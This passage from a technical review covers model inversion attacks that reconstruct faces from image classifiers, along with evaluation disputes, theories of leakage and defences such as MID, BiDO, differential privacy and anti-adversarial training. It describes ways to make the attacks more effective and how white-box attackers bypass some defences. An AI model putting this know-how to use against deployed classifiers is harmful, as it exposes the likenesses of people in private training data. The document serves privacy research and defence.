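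For PPA on the ResNet-18, the participants accepted 67.5% of the images, compared with 91.4% for the evaluation classifier and 28.4% for Gemini. All three figures are for the same attack on the same kind of target, so the estimate of how much the classifier overstates success depends heavily on who judges the images. The participants' figure may include hasty guesses because each image got only one answer, whereas the later set of 215 images required several people to agree. That set also covered other attacks, so it can't show whether 67.5% or 28.4% is closer to the truth.

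The human answers can also be used to compare evaluation classifiers. Ho and colleagues tried three replacements for the standard Inception-v3, hoping to reduce the transfer of errors from the target: a MaxViT, an Inception-v3 with *adversarial training* (in which a network learns from images that an attacker has slightly altered to fool it), and an *ensemble* of three classifiers. The middle column can be derived from the other figures.

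| Evaluation classifier | Attack accuracy | Accepted, of images people accepted | Accepted, of images people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Inception-v3 | 91% | 93% | 89% |
| MaxViT | 79% | 82% | 74% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 68% | 71% | 63% |
| Ensemble of three | 76% | 77% | 72% |

The adversarially trained classifier accepts almost exactly as many images as the participants did, but often different ones. It accepts 63% of the faces that people rejected and rejects 29% of those they accepted. All three replacements are stricter than the standard classifier but not much better at telling good reconstructions from bad ones.

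Attacks do better in other human studies, which use easier tests. In An and colleagues' user study, 88% of participants on average preferred MIRROR's reconstructions to those from earlier methods. However, a preference only ranks the attacks, and participants may prefer a sharper image even if it isn't a convincing likeness.

Their line-up test is more informative, since participants chose the right person 89% of the time even among lookalikes, compared with 20% for guessing. Shared sex or hair colour can't easily explain that result, so at least some attacks do reveal a recognisable face. But because the right person is in the line-up, participants only have to pick the closest face. A reconstruction could pass this test even if people comparing it directly with a photo of the target would say they were different people.

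Which measure of success matters depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker with a short list of candidates only needs a reconstruction that looks more like the right person than the others on the list, while an attacker trying to picture a stranger needs one that is recognizable without any candidates to compare it with.

### Scoring the same images with a robust classifier

Smith and colleagues also changed the evaluation classifier, but tested a wider range of targets. They scored the same PPA reconstructions with a standard Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training should make a classifier rely more on features that people can see. On real photographs, the standard classifier was 97% accurate for FaceScrub and 91% for CelebA, while the adversarially trained one was 93% and 83% accurate.

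The targets were ResNet-152 classifiers, some trained normally and others trained adversarially at one of two strengths. The last column gives the distance between the reconstructions and the private photographs in FaceNet's feature space.

| Target's training (private data) | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (FaceScrub) | 82% | 46% | 0.81 |
| Weaker adversarial (FaceScrub) | 68% | 93% | 0.76 |
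| Stronger adversarial (FaceScrub) | 43% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Ordinary (CelebA) | 46% | 52% | 0.85 |
| Weaker adversarial (CelebA) | 42% | 71% | 0.82 |
| Stronger adversarial (CelebA) | 27% | 73% | 0.89 |

On FaceScrub, changing the evaluator reverses which target appears to leak more. The standard evaluator gives 82% for images reconstructed from the ordinary target and 43% for those from the strongly adversarially trained one. The robust evaluator gives 46% and 90% for the same images. FaceScrub results were similar for DenseNet-169 targets and for IF-GMI's reconstructions from the ResNet-152.

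Smith and colleagues argue that standard evaluation misses leakage from robust targets. They say that reconstructions from these targets show visible facial structure, which the standard Inception-v3 only partly uses because it also relies on patterns that people can't see.

Another possible explanation is that an evaluator may share some mistakes with a target that had the same kind of training. On FaceScrub, reconstructions score 82% or 90% when the target and the evaluator had the same kind of training. They score 46% with the strongly trained target and a standard evaluator, and 43% with the ordinary target and the robust evaluator. The robust evaluator was even trained with the same limit on pixel changes as the strongly trained target.

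The CelebA results don't completely fit this explanation, because the robust evaluator also scores the ordinary target slightly higher than the standard evaluator does. FaceNet distances don't settle the matter either. By this measure, images from the weakly adversarially trained target are closest to the private photographs and those from the strongly trained target are furthest away, although the robust evaluator accepts about 90% of the latter on FaceScrub. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth and use the disagreement between the two to measure how much the score depends on the choice of evaluator.

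### Overstated or understated?

The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because they emphasise different targets. Ho and colleagues mainly examined attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers, whose errors a standard evaluator is likely to share. When Smith and colleagues changed only the evaluator, they found the clearest undercounting for adversarially trained targets.

Ho and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both found that PPA's measured accuracy against undefended targets trained on FaceScrub fell when the evaluator was adversarially trained. It fell from 91% to 68% in Ho and colleagues' test and from 82% to 46% in Smith and colleagues', and so fell even in the study that warns of understated leakage. The sizes of the drops aren't comparable because the targets had different architectures and the evaluators had different adversarial training.

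Smith and colleagues' broader claim that measured accuracy understates what an attacker could obtain also rests on stronger searches, which raised accuracy against most targets. Many of the counted successes could still be false positives, because a measured result depends on both the search and the scoring. A weak search can miss information that a better search would extract from the classifier, while a lenient evaluator counts images that reveal little. An attack accuracy of 80% may therefore overstate what the images at hand reveal and underestimate what an attacker could eventually obtain.

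## What in the classifier makes the search succeed

The same attack can succeed against one classifier and fail against another that recognises the same people almost as well, so the generator and the search can't fully explain the result. Researchers have proposed three properties of the classifier that may also matter: how well it predicts, which way its gradients point, and what kind of visual pattern it relies on.

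### Predictive power

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem that ties a classifier's exposure to how well it predicts. They divide an image into a sensitive part $x_s$, which the attacker wants, and a non-sensitive part $x_n$, such as the background, which the attacker may already have. For an attacker who starts with nothing, $x_s$ is the whole image. The *predictive power* of a classifier $f$ for a person $y$ is

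$$U_f(x_n, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p(x_s \mid y, x_n)}\left[\log p_f(y \mid x_s, x_n) - \log p_f(y \mid x_n)\right]$$

The first term is the log of the class probability for the full image. The second is the log of the class probability without the sensitive part, where the probability is averaged over all the faces that could fill the gap. The expectation is over real images of the person, so $U_f$ measures how much their face raises the classifier's probability for them.

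An attacker who knows how common each possible face is can apply Bayes' rule:

$$p_f(x_s \mid y, x_n) = \frac{p_f(y \mid x_s, x_n)\, p(x_s \mid x_n)}{p_f(y \mid x_n)}$$

According to the theorem, the classifier with more predictive power brings this distribution closer to the true distribution of the person's images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof consists of putting the formula into the definition of the divergence, which gives

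$$\text{KL}\big(p(x_s \mid y, x_n)\,\|\,p_f(x_s \mid y, x_n)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x_s \mid y, x_n)}{p(x_s \mid x_n)}\right] - U_f(x_n, y)$$

The first term on the right is the error of an attacker who doesn't have the classifier and knows only what faces in general look like. The classifier reduces that error by exactly $U_f$.

Suppose there are only two possible faces, A and B, which are equally common, and the person has face A. Without a classifier, the divergence is $\log 2 = 0.69$.

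| Class probability for A | for B | $U_f$ | Attacker's probability that the face is A | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last classifier assigns the right face higher confidence than the other classifiers do, but it assigns the wrong face the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help the search distinguish them.

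The theorem assumes that the attacker has a fairly good estimate of $p(x_s \mid x_n)$, the distribution of faces among the private images, but a generator trained on public images only approximates it. The theorem also describes an attacker who computes the whole distribution, whereas GMI returns a single image and follows Bayes' rule only loosely.

Yeom and colleagues had earlier linked exposure to overfitting, which seems to contradict the theorem, since an overfitted classifier predicts new images less well. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two results concern different attackers. Yeom's attacker already knows how images and labels are generally related and wants a fact about one training example, while GMI's attacker wants to learn what a person looks like.

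To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training images per class, and trained networks with and without dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside the network). GMI generally did better against networks with more predictive power, whatever their architecture. They measured predictive power as the drop in test accuracy when the sensitive part was missing, so the experiment tested the general idea rather than $U_f$ itself.

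### Directions the generator can follow

Peng and colleagues (2025) give a geometric explanation in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. They noticed that the gradients guiding the search look like noise when displayed as images, even when the search ends on a convincing face. They argue that the generator filters out the noise.

The filter follows from the chain rule that GMI's search already uses, $\nabla_z L = J^{\top} \nabla_x L$, where $J$ holds the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent number. A descent step of size $\eta$ changes the image by approximately

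$$G(z - \eta \nabla_z L) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_x L$$

Each column of $J$ is the change to the image when one latent number moves. Multiplying the pixel gradient by $J^{\top}$ takes its dot product with each column, so any part of the gradient at right angles to all the columns contributes nothing. Multiplying the result by $J$ then gives a change in pixels that is a weighted sum of the columns. All such sums make up the *tangent space* of the generator manifold, which is the set of directions in which an image can move a small step and remain one that the generator can produce.

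Suppose an image has three pixels and a gradient of (1, 2, 10), and the generator can change only the first two pixels. The search then follows (1, 2, 0). If one latent number changes the first pixel twice as fast as the other changes the second, the search follows (4, 2, 0), because the factor of 2 enters once through $J^{\top}$ and again through $J$. The generator therefore removes the directions it can't produce and gives more weight to those in which the image changes fastest.

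To measure how much of a gradient survives, Peng and colleagues use a matrix $P$ that keeps the available directions without stretching them. They obtain it from the singular value decomposition of $J$, which finds a set of perpendicular directions spanning the same tangent space. The *alignment score* is

$$\frac{\lVert P\, \nabla_x L \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}$$

For the three-pixel gradient it is $\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{105} = 0.22$. A score of 1 would mean that the generator can follow the whole gradient.

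Even a random gradient gets a score above zero. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over all $d$ pixel directions, so the $k$ available directions contain $k/d$ of it, and the score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 100 latent numbers and 12,288 pixel values, that is 0.090. For a StyleGAN with 512 latent numbers and images of 224 by 224 pixels, it is 0.058.

Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly above these baselines, and their scores stayed low as the search raised the class probability. At a score of 0.1, 1% of the gradient's squared length lies in directions in which the generator can change the image. A search over pixels also follows the other 99%, which is consistent with its failure on deep networks.

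The filter works the same way for every classifier, so it doesn't explain why some leak more than others. Peng and colleagues propose that a classifier leaks more when its gradients are better aligned. But in the toy case, gradients of (1, 2, 10) and (1, 2, 0) have alignment scores of 0.22 and 1, and the generator turns both into the same step. Better alignment can therefore help the search only if the part of the gradient that passes the filter also becomes more informative.

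### Training a classifier to have aligned gradients

Peng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by adding an alignment term to a classifier's training loss. The gradient that a search will follow doesn't exist yet during training, but the gradient of any class loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. The term therefore rewards alignment between these gradients and the available directions. They got those directions from the decoder of an image model that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

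Computing the alignment for every logit would be slow, so the training uses the alignment of their sum. Peng and colleagues justify this with an inequality that doesn't hold in general. Suppose two logits have gradients of (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), and the generator can follow only the first direction. Each logit has an alignment of 0.71, but their sum, whose gradient is (1.4, 0), has an alignment of 1. The shortcut still seems to have worked, because alignment also rose during the attacks when measured with a different generator.

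The target classifiers recognised 100 people from CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels. The attack was GMI with the logit loss and a StyleGAN. A random gradient would score 0.14 with this decoder.

| Alignment score in training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary) | 96.5% | 77.9% | 1,452 |
| 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% | 1,414 |
| 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% | 1,408 |
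| 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% | 1,614 |

Nearly doubling the alignment raised attack accuracy by 3 points, although the classifier had become less accurate. At the highest alignment, attack accuracy fell below its starting level. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the classifier's lower test accuracy, and they saw the same rise and fall with another architecture. These results support the hypothesis only weakly because the rise is small and they ran only one attack per classifier.

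Alignment hardly changed as ordinary classifiers' test accuracy improved during training, so it can't explain why more accurate classifiers tend to leak more.

An attacker can also improve alignment during the attack, without changing the classifier. At each step, Peng and colleagues made 50 altered copies of the current image and averaged their gradients. Averaging should cancel the components that vary randomly between copies and keep the consistent ones. One version adds random noise to the copies, and the other crops, flips and slightly rotates them. The table gives PPA's attack accuracy with a generator trained on FFHQ.

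| Target (private data) | PPA | Noise | Crops, flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (FaceScrub) | 81.5% | 83.8% | 93.8% |
| DenseNet-121 (FaceScrub) | 76.3% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| ResNeSt-50 (FaceScrub) | 71.4% | 73.0% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-18 (CelebA) | 86.1% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| DenseNet-121 (CelebA) | 81.9% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| ResNeSt-50 (CelebA) | 71.1% | 75.9% | 79.5% |

The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. At 64 by 64 pixels, the results were less consistent. Averaging over noisy copies raised the accuracy of one KED-MI attack from 60% to 77% but lowered PLG-MI's by 1 to 2 points. Neither version improved KED-MI much when the public images came from FFHQ.

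Averaging raised the alignment scores in the one attack where Peng and colleagues compared them. But averaging may also help for the same reason as PPA's random crops, so the gains don't show that alignment was responsible.

### Patterns that people can and can't see

The third explanation draws on research on adversarial examples. A classifier can use *robust features*, which survive small changes to an image and tend to be visible to people, such as the shape of a jaw. It can also use *non-robust features*, which people can't see and which tiny changes can reverse, but which still help it classify new images correctly. If a classifier recognises someone mainly by non-robust features, a search may find an image that the classifier assigns to that person but that doesn't look like them.

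Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found early evidence for this in *Robust or Private?*, using adversarial training, which makes a classifier rely more on robust features. They trained two networks ordinarily and one adversarially on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "bird" and "truck". They then searched for an image of each class by adjusting the pixels of a plain grey image.

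The search reached the class "bird" within 3 steps with an ordinary network, but the image was meaningless. It took 1,136 steps with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, and the image looked like a bird. Images found with the adversarially trained network were also closer to the nearest training photographs, at an average pixel distance of 82, compared with 97 and 133 for the ordinary networks.

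Mejia and colleagues then ran the recognisable bird image through the ordinary network. The network's logit for "bird" was 21, almost twice the average of 11 for training images, but the meaningless image had reached 150. The ordinary network evidently responds to what a bird looks like, but a search for the highest score finds images that score even higher by exploiting non-robust features.

A GAN did not fully solve the problem. Mejia and colleagues trained one using the class loss from the ordinary networks, and its generator soon learned to add faint noise that fooled the target classifier. Its images then resembled the public data more than the private data.

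This study used only one fully trained robust network and judged the images mostly by eye. A recognisable image of a bird also reveals much less than one of a person would. The finding doesn't fully hold for newer attacks. Smith and colleagues report that adversarially trained classifiers leak far less than expected from their robustness.

### Does memorising the training data expose it?

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that defences should not target the amount of information a classifier's outputs or inner layers retain about its training images. Many researchers design defences to reduce that information because they assume that retaining too much of it makes a classifier leak. Torp and colleagues tested this assumption in three ways, using PPA against face recognisers trained on FaceScrub.

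They began with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), the usual measure in this field of how strongly a layer's values depend on the input image. A higher HSIC means stronger dependence. The last column gives HSIC after each of the four main stages of a ResNet-152.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 88% | 72, 72, 73, 73 |
| MID (limits what passes to the last layer) | 95% | 39% | 72, 73, 73, 62 |
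| TL-DMI (keeps early layers from other data) | 91% | 19% | 72, 73, 73, 73 |
| NegLS (makes the classifier overconfident) | 91% | 16% | 72, 72, 72, 74 |
| RoLSS (removes a shortcut between layers) | 89% | 47% | 72, 72, 30, 62 |
| BiDO (penalises HSIC in training) | 93% | 78% | 74, 74, 74, 74 |
| BiDO, retuned | 94% | 82% | 2, 1, 9, 72 |

The two strongest defences barely changed HSIC, and BiDO, which is meant to lower it, raised it slightly. When Torp and colleagues retuned BiDO so that HSIC fell sharply in the first three stages, the classifier leaked slightly more than it did with BiDO's standard settings.

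These results show that HSIC is a poor guide to exposure, but they are weaker evidence about how information itself relates to exposure. In the retuned classifier, HSIC rises from 9 after the third stage to 72 after the fourth. The fourth stage receives only the output of the third, so its own output can't contain more information about the image. HSIC, at least as researchers estimate it here, must therefore be measuring something other than the amount of information.

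In the next test, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that each class became a random mixture of people. The network could fit these labels only by memorising individual photographs. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 0.1% on new ones, and PPA recovered nothing useful. In FaceNet's feature space, the reconstructions were 1.25 from the nearest training photograph of their class, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary classifier, even though each shuffled class contained many different faces and so offered more chances of a close match.

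Memorising photographs is therefore not enough to expose them to PPA. But PPA searches for the appearance that a class's images share, and the images in these classes had no shared appearance. A method that searches for individual images, like the one Haim and colleagues used on small two-class networks, might still recover the photographs. The test also does not show whether memorisation makes a normal classifier, whose classes do have a shared appearance, more exposed.

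In the last test, Torp and colleagues trained a mask to keep as few pixel positions as possible while still allowing accurate classification. They then blanked all the other positions, 97.8% of the pixels, in every photograph before training the final ResNet-152. They compared this network with an ordinary one whose training they stopped early so that its test accuracy would be similar.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, PPA | Attack accuracy, IF-GMI |
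|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 88% | 99% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 91.7% | 63% | 89% |
| Trained on 2.2% of the pixels | 91.0% | 59% | 86% |

Removing all but about 1,100 of the photographs' 50,176 pixels, which left about as many as in a 33 by 33 thumbnail, gave little more protection than stopping the training early. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a small sample can contain a good deal of information about a face. The generator fills in the rest from what it learned about faces in general, as Torp and colleagues acknowledge, so the attack recovers a likeness of the person and not the missing pixel values.

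The result undermines some mathematical privacy guarantees. These limit how precisely any *unbiased* estimate, one that is correct on average, could recover the training data. For pixels that the classifier never saw, no unbiased estimate exists, so the guarantee is as strong as possible. But an attacker who uses a generator draws on outside knowledge of faces, so the estimate is biased and the limit doesn't apply.

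### Making a classifier rely on invisible patterns

After arguing against the information account, Torp and colleagues looked for a connection with robustness. They measured *robust accuracy*, the share of images a classifier still gets right after an attacker changes every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ to fool it. Almost every classifier scored 0% at the usual limit of about 8 brightness levels out of 255, so they used much smaller limits, all below one level.

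They then fitted a formula to 18 classifiers, which were either undefended or protected by MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

$$\text{attack accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{test}} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

Here $A_{\text{test}}$ is ordinary test accuracy and the other terms are robust accuracy at three values of $\epsilon$. Classifiers with lower robust accuracy leaked less. The formula explained about 93% of the variation in PPA's attack accuracy ($R^2 = 0.93$), or 95% in a version that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Test accuracy alone explained about 43%.

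A formula with five adjustable numbers can fit 18 points closely without capturing a general law. For IF-GMI's attack accuracy against the same kinds of classifier, $R^2$ was only 0.63, or 0.84 in the second version. The relationship also failed for defences such as NegLS and RoLSS. Torp and colleagues had expected this, because those defences work by disrupting the attacker's gradients. Smith and colleagues later extended the comparison to more defences.

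To find out whether non-robust features actually cause the protection, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. *Anti-adversarial training* repeats the following steps:

1. Take a photograph of one person, say Anna, and pick another person at random, say Ben.
2. Find a tiny change to the pixels that moves the current classifier towards answering "Ben".
3. Train the classifier to answer "Anna" for the original photograph and "Ben" for the changed one.

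The two photographs look identical to a person, so only the invisible change can tell the classifier to answer "Ben". The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y')\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, $\delta$ is the change, $y$ is Anna, $y'$ is Ben and $\lambda$ is 0.04. No pixel changes by more than 0.00015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

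Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, with five chosen at random for anti-adversarial training. PPA's attack accuracy was 84% against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against the five with anti-adversarial training. In the main comparison, a network trained this way was only slightly less accurate on the test set than an ordinary one (94% compared with 96%). But changing the images by up to 0.00001 per pixel cut its accuracy to 12%, while the ordinary network stayed at 96%.

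This is much stronger evidence than the regression, because the training method was the only planned difference between the two groups. It shows that anti-adversarial training defeats PPA, but not why. The network may no longer contain much visible information about a face, or it may still contain that information but have gradients too erratic for PPA to follow. IF-GMI and PPDG-MI did no better than 8% against the main network, but they follow the same gradients, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

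### Whether the explanations conflict

Anti-adversarial training seems to contradict the theorem about predictive power, since the classifiers remain accurate but leak far less. So does MID, which has a test accuracy only one point below the ordinary classifier's but less than half the attack accuracy. The theorem's assumption about the attacker's knowledge probably explains more of this apparent contradiction than the difference between test accuracy and $U_f$ does.

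Suppose every real photograph of a person shows face A and also contains a pattern that nobody can see, and the classifier responds only to the pattern. An attacker with a perfect model of real photographs could infer the face, because the model would link the pattern to face A. A GAN trained on other people would not contain that link. If it can produce the pattern on any face, or can't produce it at all, the search reveals nothing about the person's appearance. The theorem would still be correct, but it requires a good estimate of the image distribution, which the attacker would lack.

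Predictive power still matters among classifiers with the same kind of training. Stopping a network early lowered its test accuracy by 4 points and PPA's attack accuracy by 25 points. In the regression, test accuracy had no clear effect once robust accuracy was included, but the estimate was so imprecise that one more point of test accuracy could go with a rise or fall of up to one point in attack accuracy.

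The geometric and feature-based accounts may describe the same thing. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a tiny change to the pixels greatly affects the logits, so it makes up much of the gradient. If the generator can't produce that change, the alignment score is low. The training that Peng and colleagues designed to raise alignment also made the gradients look more like faces, as one would expect if the classifier relied more on visible features.

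If so, anti-adversarial training should lower the alignment score, and the classifiers that Peng and colleagues trained for alignment should be harder to fool with small changes to an image. Neither group tested this, because Torp and colleagues did not measure alignment and Peng and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy.

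## Defences, and what happens when the search adapts

Defences against model inversion change how a classifier is trained, how its layers connect or what it returns to users. A good defence lowers attack accuracy without lowering the classifier's test accuracy much. It also has to keep working when the attacker adapts the search to it, which the original tests of these defences checked only partly.

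### Limiting what the classifier carries

MID, which Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) introduced in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, penalises the *mutual information* between the image $X$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$. This measures how much knowing one tells you about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. The training loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] + \lambda I(X; \hat{Y})$$

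Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for images, so MID instead limits how much information an inner layer's output $Z$ carries about the image. The network computes a mean and a spread for each number in $Z$, then draws the number at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The prediction depends on the image only through $Z$, so $I(X; \hat{Y})$ can't exceed $I(X; Z)$.

The usual upper estimate of $I(X; Z)$ has the same form as VMI's penalty on latent vectors. A component of $Z$ with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.8 to the estimate, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 adds only 0.125. The second component hardly distinguishes one image from another, because its noise is larger than its signal. Training therefore keeps a precise signal only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

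Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, object that an accurate prediction has to depend on the image, so MID's penalty works directly against the classifier's purpose. They trained a face recogniser with a similar penalty on the link between input and output. When they raised its weight from 5 to 20, test accuracy fell from about 85% to 0.15%. Their own defence, BiDO, applies two opposing terms to the inner layers $Z_j$:

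$$L + \lambda_x \sum_j d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j d(Z_j, Y)$$

The first sum weakens each layer's dependence on the image, and the second strengthens its dependence on the label $Y$. The better-performing version measures dependence $d$ with HSIC, which it estimates from a batch of $N$ images:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2} \text{Tr}(KHLH)$$

$K$ holds the similarity between every pair of images, $L$ (here a matrix) holds the similarity between their features, and $H$ subtracts averages. For two images, HSIC reduces to $(1-k)(1-l)$, where $k$ is the similarity of the images and $l$ that of their features. If both are 0.1, HSIC is 0.81. If the layer gives the two images nearly the same features, so that $l$ is 0.9, HSIC falls to 0.09. The first sum therefore favours layers that give different photographs similar features, while the second keeps the features of different people distinct.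 When Peng and colleagues removed the second sum, test accuracy fell to 0.8%.

They compared the defences on a CelebA face recogniser, using KED-MI as the attack.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 76% |
| MID | 79% | 70% |
| BiDO with HSIC | 80% | 47% |
| BiDO with HSIC, stronger weights | 53% | 17% |

BiDO clearly gave more protection than MID for the same loss of accuracy. The reason is less clear, since Torp and colleagues later found that BiDO's standard settings did not lower HSIC.

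TL-DMI takes a network that someone has already trained on public photographs and keeps its early layers fixed. Only the later layers train on the private data:

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{late}}} \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x; \theta_{\text{early}}, \theta_{\text{late}}), y)\right]$$

The idea is that fewer weights can then encode private information.

MIDRE blanks a random region of the training images, replacing $x$ with $m \odot x$, where the mask $m$ is 0 inside the region and 1 elsewhere. The region changes each time, so the network still receives every part of the face over the course of training. The aim is to make the features of these incomplete faces differ from those of the complete faces that a generator produces.

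### Disturbing the gradient

Other defences leave the information in place but make it harder for a search to use. *Negative label smoothing*, or NegLS, trains the classifier with the same kind of loss that Smith and colleagues later used in their search. The gradient of this loss never fades, so training keeps pushing the logits apart and the classifier becomes overconfident.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the chosen class's logit is 5 higher than the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that logit is about −0.007. If overconfidence increases the difference to 20, the gradient is about −0.000000002, which gives little guidance to an attacker who relies on the usual losses.

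RoLSS changes the architecture. A ResNet consists of blocks that add their input $h$ to their output through a *skip connection*:

$$h' = h + F(h), \qquad \frac{dh'}{dh} = 1 + F'(h)$$

If $F'(h)$ is 0.1, the block multiplies the gradient by 1.1 on the backward pass. Without the skip connection, the factor is 0.1. RoLSS removes the skip connection in the last stage of the network, and a variant, RoLSS-SSF, only weakens it. Skip connections also help the network train, so removing one can lower test accuracy.

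Trap-MID plants a decoy. Each class $k$ gets its own trigger pattern $t_k$, and the classifier learns to answer $k$ for any image that contains it. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[L(f(x \oplus t_k), k)]$$

where $x \oplus t_k$ is an image with the trigger added and $\beta$ is a weight. A search for class $k$ can then score highly by producing something like the trigger on any face, and may never reach the right one.

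### Coarser or noisier outputs

An owner who keeps the weights secret can also alter the scores the classifier returns. Rounding the scores or adding random noise to them is simple, but Wang and colleagues found that neither stopped the attacks they tested, whatever the precision or the amount of noise. Two newer methods, Purifier and SSD, adjust the scores more selectively. Purifier uses a second network to make the scores for training images resemble those for other images. SSD makes the scores depend less on the individual image and more on its true class. Qiu and colleagues found SSD especially effective against black-box and label-only attacks, but they point out that a white-box attacker can bypass both defences.

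*Robust Privacy* protects a classifier that returns only labels. It adds random noise to many copies of the submitted image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(x + \xi) = c\right], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Small changes to the image then rarely change the label, so BREP-MI's samples around a latent vector reveal less about where the boundary is. The paper compares this with randomised response, which occasionally returns a wrong label on purpose, and with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training.

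| Defence | Accuracy | BREP-MI's attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Randomised response, 95% of labels kept | 95% | 71% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 62% | 17% |
| Majority vote, $\sigma = 0.03$ | 100% | 44% |
| Majority vote, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 98% | 21% |
| Majority vote, $\sigma = 0.06$ | 95% | 17% |

The accuracy figures come from one image for each of 1,000 people. The undefended classifier scored 100%, far above what CelebA classifiers usually achieve on new photographs, so the defence may reduce accuracy by more than these figures indicate.

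The method also guarantees that if 90% of the noisy copies get the top label and 10% the runner-up, the label can't change for any image within a distance of $1.28\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.05$ that distance is 0.064, or about 0.0006 per value when spread evenly over the 12,288 values of a 64 by 64 image. Moving to a different face changes the pixels far more, so the guarantee probably explains little of the drop in attack accuracy.

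*Robust Privacy* acknowledges that majority voting also does not stop an attacker from training a copy of the classifier on its answers. LOKT does something similar before it searches, so majority voting may affect it much less than BREP-MI.

### What differential privacy protects

*Differential privacy* is the best-known formal guarantee for training data. A training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and any set $R$ of possible classifiers,

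$$\Pr[M(S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(S') \in R] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, including one photograph in the training set can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. DP-SGD achieves this by capping the size of each training image's gradient and adding random noise at every step.

The differential privacy guarantee covers one photograph, but a face recogniser is trained on many photographs of each person. The 1,000 people commonly taken from CelebA have about 30 each. Changing 30 records multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 30, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 becomes 3, and the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. An owner could ask for a guarantee that covers all of a person's photographs together. Training would then have to give nearly the same classifier with or without them, so the classifier could hardly recognise that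 person.

Wang and colleagues make a related argument with a guessing game. The attacker receives a classifier and has to say whether its training images had their real labels or labels drawn independently of the sensitive features. The two datasets differ in all $n$ records, so with $\delta = 0$ the chance of a correct guess is at most

$$\frac{e^{n\varepsilon}}{e^{n\varepsilon} + 1}$$

For 30,000 images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is practically 1, so it rules nothing out. To keep it at 52.5%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.000003, which requires far too much noise for a useful classifier. Wang and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can't prevent inversion at a reasonable accuracy, but the calculation shows only that the guarantee doesn't ensure protection. The added noise might still hinder a particular attack.

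Zhang and colleagues tested differential privacy against GMI on handwritten digits, because they found it hard to train a useful face recogniser with it. They trained the target classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and the GAN on 5 to 9. The attacker also had a copy of each private image with its centre masked. They trained four versions of the classifier with differential privacy, at $\varepsilon$ values of 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10, and one with no noise.

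GMI beat the GAN alone at every setting, and it did better at 0.10 than at about 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that limiting what the network learns from single images may push it towards the general features of a class, which GMI looks for. They also used a smaller learning rate for the classifier at 0.10, so the noise may not explain the increase. Thousands of images share a digit's general shape, so recovering it reveals nothing about any one writer, but recovering the general look of a class in a face recogniser reveals a person's face.

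DP-SGD can lose even its formal guarantee about single records when the classifier is accurate enough to be practical. The DP-SGD classifiers in *Robust Privacy* had $\varepsilon$ between 3 million and 115 million, which is too large to guarantee anything. Their noise still reduced BREP-MI's success in experiments, but no formal proof supports that protection.

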